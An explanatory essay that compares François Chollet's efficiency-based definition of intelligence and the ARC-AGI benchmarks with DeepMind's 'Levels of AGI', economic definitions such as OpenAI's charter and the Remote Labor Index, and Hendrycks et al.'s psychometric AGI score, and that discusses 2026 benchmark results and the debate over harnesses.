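# Chollet's definition of intelligence compared with later definitions and measures of AGI

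## Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or sorts photographs. Several companies say their goal is AGI, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and people who work on AI risk use it to mark a point after which they expect the dangers to change. They do not all mean the same thing by it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade systems against percentiles of skilled adults, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to score them on a list of human cognitive abilities. Whether a system counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition. For example, a model might do most office work well but need thousands of practice rounds to learn a card game that a child learns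 in ten minutes. It would be at least a candidate for AGI under OpenAI's definition, but would fail a definition based on how efficiently a system learns.

The best-known definition of that kind comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticized his field for measuring skill at particular tasks and treating it as intelligence. Playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn the game, using abilities that would serve for many other things. A machine's skill doesn't support the same conclusion, because its developers can program in the knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They can also supply practically unlimited training data.

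Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores every situation in its training samples and responds to a new situation as it would to the most similar stored one. With enough samples of a video game, the table can play at any level of skill, but nothing in it helps with another game. His real-world example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it.

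### The measure

Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. A task is anything that presents situations and scores the responses, such as a game or a puzzle. The system produces a program for handling the task, and skill is the average score that program would get over all possible test runs. The scope is the set of tasks that the system can learn to do well enough and that the person measuring cares about. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts on the task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising.

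Generalization difficulty needs an example, and Chollet gives a small one. A system sees two labelled points on a line: −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". Then comes the test point, −0.1, whose label is "true", and the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that keeps both old points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The simplest behaviour that was enough in training was not enough in the test, and the difficulty of a task is the distance between the two, which Chollet measures in program length:

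$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

$H(\text{Sol})$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test. $H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})$ is the length of the shortest program that produces that solution when given the simplest perfect training solution. The ratio is zero when the training solution already reaches the required skill in the test, and close to one when it doesn't help. (Chollet's prose describes the ratio as the share of the test solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the share left unexplained, and his discussion of it follows the formula.) His full measure uses a stricter version in which the program can also draw on the system's initial state, so that knowledge the developers put in lowers the difficulty.

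In simplified form, the full measure is

$$\text{Intelligence} \approx \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{GD}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

where "value" is the weight that the evaluator puts on the task. The original also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. Priors and experience are both fractions of the length of the solution. Experience adds up step by step, and a slow learner that has to meet the same lesson again pays for it again, which means that its total can exceed one.

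In a hypothetical example, systems A and B learn an unfamiliar board game. Both start with priors of 0.2 and end up winning 80% of their games, so skill is 0.8. The value is set at 1 and the difficulty at 0.6. A needs experience of 0.8 to reach this level, while B learns little from each game and needs 2.8. A therefore scores 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.48, and B scores 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.16, though they would tie on a test of playing strength alone. A third system, C, also wins 80% of its games, but its developers wrote in a winning strategy beforehand. Because its initial state already contains the solution, the difficulty for C is zero and so is its score.

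Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given result. Chollet knew this and hoped for computable approximations. He presented the formula as a guide for research and test design, and said it was not the "one true" definition of intelligence. He also set no threshold at which a system becomes AGI. He saw general intelligence as a spectrum, always relative to a scope. Human intelligence is itself fairly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points, but when looking for the longest route they do worse than a very crude rule of thumb.

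The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs his tests. Its *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence and defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a fuller definition, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is much more demanding than anything in the 2019 paper. "Any skill" covers the whole human range, which no finite set of puzzles can establish, and "efficiently" now has to account for both priors and experience, which Chollet had counted separately.

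### How the tests stand in for it

Because the formula cannot be calculated in practice, the ARC tests hold some of its terms roughly fixed and measure what is left. To control priors, the designers rely only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which includes understanding that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of small numbers and geometry. The tasks use no language or cultural symbols. To keep generalization difficulty high, the designers write new tasks and hide them from both the developers and their systems.

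The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and the output grid produced by an unstated rule. The test-taker then has three tries to produce the exact output for a new input. The test is designed to give the test-taker very little experience of each task. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. AI systems continued to struggle with the test until late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 model passed 75%, according to the news site The Decoder. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles require combining several rules. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

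The problem Chollet had described in 2019 then appeared in his own tests. When the Foundation ran Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, the prompt contained grids of plain numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also describes how a developer could go further, deliberately or not, by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, checking the answers automatically, and training on the successful reasoning. A model that had practised on enough near-copies would have very little left to learn in the test.

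ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games on a 64×64 grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to learn by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models through their makers' servers, and 55 are kept private for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The designers also checked for novelty with a test that resembles Chollet's ratio. If a single program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

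The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person takes when playing for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. The score for each level is the baseline divided by the system's count, squared, and capped just above the score for matching the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight.

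The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games describes people collectively, not any one person's score, because a game qualified if at least two of its ten testers completed it. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The measure therefore captures experience gained during the test but leaves out computation, time and everything that happened in training.

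### The scores of 2026 and the quarrel over harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to the top of the scale in under nine months. In the table, the March figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, the July figure from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These figures are all for the semi-private games. The December figures come from results that the Foundation released on 4 December, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

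| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official, no harness | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

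A harness is the software around a model that handles its memory, tools and repeated calls. In March the Foundation refused to use one for official scores, arguing that a harness can contain a lot of its designer's intelligence. It had test results to support this concern. Researchers it hired built harnesses when they could see only three of the public games, and the Foundation then tested those harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another, it scored 0% either way.

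OpenAI raised a different objection. The Decoder reported that in the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action, so it had to work the game out again from what it had written in its last replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which the model kept its reasoning from move to move and summarised older material instead of dropping it. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Foundation replied that its official scores use the same standard set-up for everybody, without settings specific to one company, so that the comparison is fair.

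By September the Foundation was publishing both kinds of score. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between calls and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI had wanted. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two differed by 37 points at its best settings and by 60 points at medium reasoning effort (38.6% against 98.4%).

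Chollet's formula gives some guidance on which score to use, because it measures a whole learning system. A harness with game strategies written into it adds to the system's priors and should count against the score. A harness that only lets a model remember its earlier reasoning adds no knowledge of any game, and human players already have that kind of memory. So the higher figure seems the better estimate of how well Astra learns these games, while the Standard figure is more useful for ranking different companies' models, which was the Foundation's purpose.

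The harness that Zeng and colleagues built falls somewhere in between. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Without changes to the models, it scored about 99% on the public games, where Sol alone had scored 13%. But those are the easier games, and the Foundation had already released a script that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The result is interesting because ARC Prize later observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, in its own shorthand, though no harness prompted it to. The Foundation had predicted in March that the more general harness ideas would become part of the models.

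Smaller systems improved as well. Faisal reports that the top competition entry on ARC-AGI-2, by Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% on hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the winner a year earlier. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. These entries run offline, without access to the big commercial models.

### Two objections

A long-standing doubt about the ARC-AGI tests is that they may measure only skill at grid puzzles. Chollet partly conceded this in 2019. He wrote that a good benchmark should show a statistical relationship between its scores and success at real-world tasks, that ARC had not shown one, and that his hopes for what solving it would mean were highly speculative. In support, he argued that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how they do at other mental work, but he had also warned against applying such inferences to machines.

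The Foundation replies by pointing to the tests' record. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years while language models grew much larger, then jumped when models that reason before answering appeared, and those models went on to make AI coding agents commercially useful. ARC-AGI-3 has also widened the test to include exploring, choosing goals and planning. This is some evidence for the tests, but the record covers only one or two episodes, and a result from July 2026 fits it poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8% on the games when, according to OpenAI, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics. A defender can answer that mathematics offers endless checkable practice, so training can produce skill there. Perhaps so, but much of the low score came from the missing memory, and anyone who had read it as a measure of the model's intelligence would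 have been badly misled within weeks. A high score is safer to interpret, because it shows that the system quickly learns small, unfamiliar, turn-based worlds. How far that ability extends beyond such worlds is still an open question, and Hendrycks and colleagues make abstract puzzles only one part of a larger battery.

The other complaint is that the goalposts keep moving. After AI systems beat ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 replaced it, ARC-AGI-3 followed, and Faisal reports that the Foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027. In 2019 Chollet responded to an older form of this complaint, the historian Pamela McCorduck's remark that whenever a computer does something clever, critics say it isn't thinking. He answered that no fixed task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine, so critics are right to be unimpressed when a machine masters one. In his view, the definition stays the same,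 but each test becomes less useful as developers train towards it. The Gemini episode supports his point about the tests.

This answer is fair but incomplete. The Foundation picks tasks that are "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and a test built that way will show a gap at launch whatever the state of AI in general. A low opening score is therefore weak evidence of how large the remaining gap is. The procedure ends when designers can no longer find such tasks, and how quickly AI systems beat ARC-AGI-3 suggests they are getting harder to find. The Foundation plans to depart from this approach with ARC-AGI-4, which will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. If ordinary people cannot do those on first contact either, the test will no longer compare machines with the human learner in the Foundation's definition, and it will look much more like a change of goal.

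### Does a near-perfect score meet the definition?

GPT-6 Astra has met part of the Foundation's definition. In games it had supposedly never seen, it took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is human-level efficiency by the only measure the test uses. But 55 grid games cannot show whether it meets the "any skill a human can" part of the definition.

Under the 2019 formula, the question has no answer yet, because half of the denominator, the model's priors, has not been measured. In Chollet's scheme, whatever a model brings from training to a new game is part of its priors, and nobody knows how much of that bears on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet thought it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, so he proposed comparing only systems with similar priors. He wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it at all. Read strictly,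 that rule excludes every large language model, because these models are trained on a good part of what people have written.

The paper also supports a more generous reading. The formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task against a system, so a huge training set is not a handicap in itself. If the hidden games are as new as the designers intended, Astra's relevant priors may be modest, and its high score means roughly what it appears to mean. If OpenAI trained it on large numbers of similar games, much of the score came from that training. The human testers also bring prior knowledge, since they are adults and many will have played video games.

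Small models trained from scratch avoid the difficulty because their training data is known. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only ARC's own puzzles with the test answers hidden. The model scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the benchmark still unsaturated for data efficiency if one excludes language models and systems that rely on large numbers of synthetic puzzles. That comparison is the relevant one under the standard Chollet set in 2019.

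## DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" and the economic definitions

Chollet's definition takes account of how a system acquired its skill. Most other definitions of AGI cover only what a system can do or what its work is worth. The best-known graded scale of this kind is "Levels of AGI", which researchers at Google DeepMind first released in 2023. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) bases the scale on six principles drawn from a review of nine earlier definitions.

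### Nine definitions and six principles

Three of the nine definitions concern whether a machine thinks or resembles something that does. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a person has to tell a machine's text from a human's. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the idea that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, applied it to systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed. Morris and colleagues found none of these usable as a test. Language models already pass some versions of Turing's game, which often shows only that people are easy to fool. Researchers have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. The networks behind today's chatbots perform well without learning the way people do, so likeness to a brain can't be a requirement.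 Morris and colleagues concluded that a definition should focus on capabilities and ignore the processes behind them.

Four more cases concern range and reliability. Shane Legg (a co-author of the paper) and Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, without specifying which tasks or which people. Murray Shanahan defined it as a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. Gary Marcus asked for flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability, and suggested five trials, among them cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. "Levels of AGI" replies that a definition needs performance as well as generality, because a model that writes code but often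 gets it wrong isn't yet good enough at it. The paper doesn't require physical tasks such as cooking, but it does require metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

The last two cases are about work and money: OpenAI's charter, and Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can make $1 million within several months. Earnings depend on laws and customers as well as on ability, so "Levels of AGI" requires only that a system be able to do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it. It says the tasks should have "ecological validity", meaning they resemble things people value in real life, including art and social life, even where that makes scoring harder. It also favors grading progress toward AGI in levels, as engineers do with self-driving cars, over setting a single endpoint.

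### The scale

"Levels of AGI" measures performance by how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality by the range of tasks over which it reaches that standard. Its own ratings of example systems are approximate and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
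| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
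| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. It judged the leading chatbots of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks, so it rated them Emerging overall.

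The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a model's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. This makes the scale stricter than it looks. A model that translated Sanskrit better than 40% of Sanskrit translators would do it better than nearly everyone alive and still fall short of Competent at that task. "Levels of AGI" doesn't always apply this standard. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people are not skilled illustrators.

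The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is even vaguer. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count, what share a system must pass, or whether any are compulsory. They say at one point that passing "the majority" of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, and at another that the required share will probably be very high, though less than 100%. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks would be Competent if a majority is enough, but only Emerging if the share must be very high. Morris and colleagues also haven't decided whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. If AI tools are allowed, the threshold rises as new models improve the median programmer's performance.

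The September 2025 revision of "Levels of AGI" kept the 2023 ratings. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a later view in *From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on the levels. The report uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". This judgement is recent, since the report cites AI-written proofs from autumn 2026, but no task-by-task rating supports it. The report also describes Competent AGI as "median human-level", which is a lower bar than the original one because the median adult can't program at all, so a model could meet it and still be Emerging on the 2023 scale.

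### Learning as one task among many

Chollet's definition is not among the nine cases. Shanahan's is the nearest, since it requires the ability to learn tasks, but it sets no limit on how much practice or prior knowledge the learner may use. Morris and colleagues cite Chollet when they describe what a future benchmark should contain. They list learning new skills as one metacognitive task, along with knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. They call learning new skills essential because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use, and they expect it to speed up progress from one level to the next. Their scheme still treats it as one of the things a system has to do well, rather than as the quantity to measure, as Chollet does.

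The three hypothetical players of the board game (quick learner A, slow learner B and pre-programmed C) win equally often, so they would all get the same performance rating for that game. C would fail a separate test of learning, and B might too. But a system could fail that one test and still pass "most" tasks, unless the benchmark's designers made passing it compulsory.

The two approaches also call for different kinds of test. ARC's designers keep out anything familiar, whereas "Levels of AGI" favors tasks that people value, which are often the tasks for which developers have the most training data. A benchmark of such tasks has an obvious connection to real life but can't easily separate learning from preparation. ARC is better at separating them, but its connection to real life is less obvious. However, Morris and colleagues write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a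 system can't is enough to show that the system has not reached a level. The ARC Prize Foundation looks for exactly such tasks, so failing its puzzles could count against a system on DeepMind's scale, even if passing them counted for little.

Unlike Chollet, the DeepMind researchers did not publish a test with their definition. They thought the job too complex for one team and outlined a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding new tasks. Until it exists, the levels are a useful vocabulary but not a measurement, because two people can give the same model different ratings with no way to settle the disagreement. In 2026, DeepMind researchers returned to the choice of tasks with a framework of cognitive abilities.

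### Defining AGI by work and money

An economic definition has an advantage here because the economy already provides a list of tasks with prices. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues place this definition around their Exceptional level, well above Competent.

The charter's definition is ambiguous in several ways. Taken literally, "work" includes plumbing and nursing, although "Levels of AGI" infers from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company didn't mean physical labour. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. The charter also doesn't specify which period's work counts. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and autonomous farm machines might have outperformed them at most of the valuable work of the time without being general in any interesting sense.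 As machines take over tasks, people move to other ones, so the definition is much harder to satisfy if it covers the new tasks too.

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI because of a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Willison (2026) traces the clause through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

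In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel never had to rule. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI continues to share revenue with it through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. So the companies, which had the most to gain from a workable definition, first defined AGI by a sum of money, then relied on a panel to verify it, and finally agreed on fixed dates instead.

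OpenAI has since used the term more loosely. Euronews (2026) noted that the company's new statement of principles, also from April, put less emphasis on AGI. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean "AGI" had become a marketing term. Brockman offered no evidence that Astra met the charter's definition.

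METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, defines *AGI* more tightly, as a system that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months. This definition does not depend on economic effects. METR says that AGI might or might not lower wages, depending on regulation and on how fast companies adopt it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, instead proposed growth of 10% in world GDP as the mark of AGI. By that test, a system could be working for years before it counted as AGI.

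### Measuring paid work

The most direct attempt to test such definitions is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three trained reviewers vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

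At the launch in late 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain came from a larger budget per project and a better harness, in which a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. In the latest figures, from November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. These come from Anthropic's comparisons, cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

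That is a very fast rise, but 41.3% is a share of the projects in the index, not of jobs or even of remote work as a whole. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that requires talking to clients, such as customer service and tutoring. It also gives every project equal weight, whatever it pays. If eight projects were worth $100 each and two were worth $2,000 each, an agent that passed only the eight cheap ones would have an automation rate of 80% while doing a sixth of the work by value. (The designers publish a separate figure for dollars earned.) A tie also counts as a pass, whereas the charter uses the word "outperform".

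The Center for AI Safety also found that the agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer for humans. The agents failed at some jobs that are quick for humans, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. The time a project takes humans is therefore a doubtful sign of its difficulty for AI across varied kinds of work. However, the average project in the index took humans 29 hours, so the finding doesn't show that agents are close to completing METR's months-long projects.

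Scoring this kind of work is expensive because it needs people. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

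OpenAI's own benchmark, GDPval, covers more ordinary professional work. It takes tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and experienced professionals compare a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI also built an automated grader, but warned that it can't fully replace the experts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a version called GDPval-AA. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had an Elo rating of 1861 on the second edition of GDPval-AA, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. Elo ratings come from pairwise contests, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the contests between them. The ratings rank models well, but a rating of 1861 doesn't by itself show how often Opus 5 matches a professional, which is the measure an economic definition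 requires.

In a smaller test, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff regularly do at the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model that gets two-thirds of a task right may save an employee a lot of time, but it has not automated the task. On this evidence, no public model meets METR's definition, and the charter's also seems out of reach for now.

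### Can developers buy their way to AGI?

The main argument for economic definitions is that they track the effects AI will have on society. An illustrator who loses her clients to a model is no better off if it learned from a hundred drawings rather than a billion. Governments planning for unemployment or tax revenue need to know what work AI can do, which a score for learning efficiency doesn't measure.

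A common objection is that economic value depends on deployment. A system might be able to do most legal work but earn nothing from it because the law requires a human lawyer. This is a problem for profit and growth as tests, but much less so for the charter's definition or METR's, which can be read as describing ability. The Remote Labor Index shows how to test ability directly, since nobody has to sell the agent's work. Profit is also a weak test because narrow products can earn it. Search advertising and smartphones have each brought in far more than $100 billion, and no one would call either a general intelligence.

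Chollet's side objects on more basic grounds. ARC Prize calls automating most valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system generalises. Suppose a company recorded millions of hours of work in every existing occupation and trained a model on all of the recordings. The model might satisfy the charter's definition. But if a new occupation appeared, the model might need another million hours of recordings to learn it, whereas a person would need a few weeks. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who similarly thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and still learn much better.

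OpenAI and METR are not trying to measure intelligence, but defending their definitions on that ground gives up the claim that their AGI is "general" in Chollet's sense. A better defence is that breadth itself makes skill hard to achieve through built-in knowledge and training alone. Morris and colleagues point out that no one can optimise a system beforehand for every possible use, and a project lasting months is full of problems that nobody recorded in advance. A system that did the vast majority of such projects at an expert level would almost have to learn on the job.

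This works well for METR's definition but less well for the benchmarks, because a developer could plausibly train for 23 categories of freelance work even if the test projects are hidden. A rising score on the Remote Labor Index is therefore good evidence about those kinds of work and weaker evidence about others. Testers could improve the evidence about new kinds of work by adding occupations that barely existed when the developers trained the model, and recording how much instruction the model needs compared with a new employee.

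ARC Prize also says that AI can automate many valuable tasks but that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. The claim about humans is hard to maintain after 2026. Genewein and colleagues include among their examples an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Such results show that heavily trained systems can make discoveries, but not how efficiently those systems learn, so the disagreement about skill gained through heavy training remains.

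## Hendrycks et al.'s psychometric definition

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The definition leaves out physical skills and isn't meant to predict which jobs AI will automate. An AI agent's score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't show whether it failed a freelance project for lack of knowledge, eyesight or memory. Psychologists have worked on the equivalent question about people for more than a century, and the paper borrows their methods. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who had earlier proposed the five trials, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the test.

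### CHC theory and the ten abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. For example, if people who do well at remembering lists of digits also tend to do well at remembering words, but are not much better than others at rotating shapes, the two memory tests probably measure a shared ability.

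Decades of such studies produced a three-level map of abilities, which *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) summarises. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow skills, such as linking a name to a face. The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, and the top level is a general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Most major intelligence tests now follow this map.

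Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the middle level and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score", with 100% meaning AGI. They scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, essays, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
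| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar puzzles, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | keeping text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information across sessions | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and generating images | 0% | 4% |
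| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Just over half of GPT-5's points come from the first three rows, which are close to school subjects. In August 2026, Hendrycks et al.'s project page still listed only these two models, so the models of 2026 have no official AGI score. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would earn some of the reasoning points GPT-5 missed, but the games in that benchmark don't test whether a model remembers anything between sessions.

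### Grading by hand

The definition consists of task descriptions with examples and pass marks, and a human grader has to work through them using the best tests available. In science, for example, a model earns one point for a top mark on one of the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, and two points for top marks on two or more. For induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern, the grader uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. Hendrycks's team has two private sets of these puzzles, each with a picture version and a version in words. For each version, a result below the human median earns nothing, a result from the 50th up to the 90th percentile earns one point, and anything higher earns two.

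To test memory storage, the grader gives the system some information, then asks about it in a new session with external tools, such as internet search, switched off. In one task, the system sees 10 to 20 words and has to recall at least 90% of them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, it has to apply a user's preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, a week later without a reminder.

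These pass marks make the score coarse. The four points for not inventing facts require an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of them. (Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) If a later model brought that down to 6%, users would notice a large improvement, but on a literal reading the model would still earn none of the four points.

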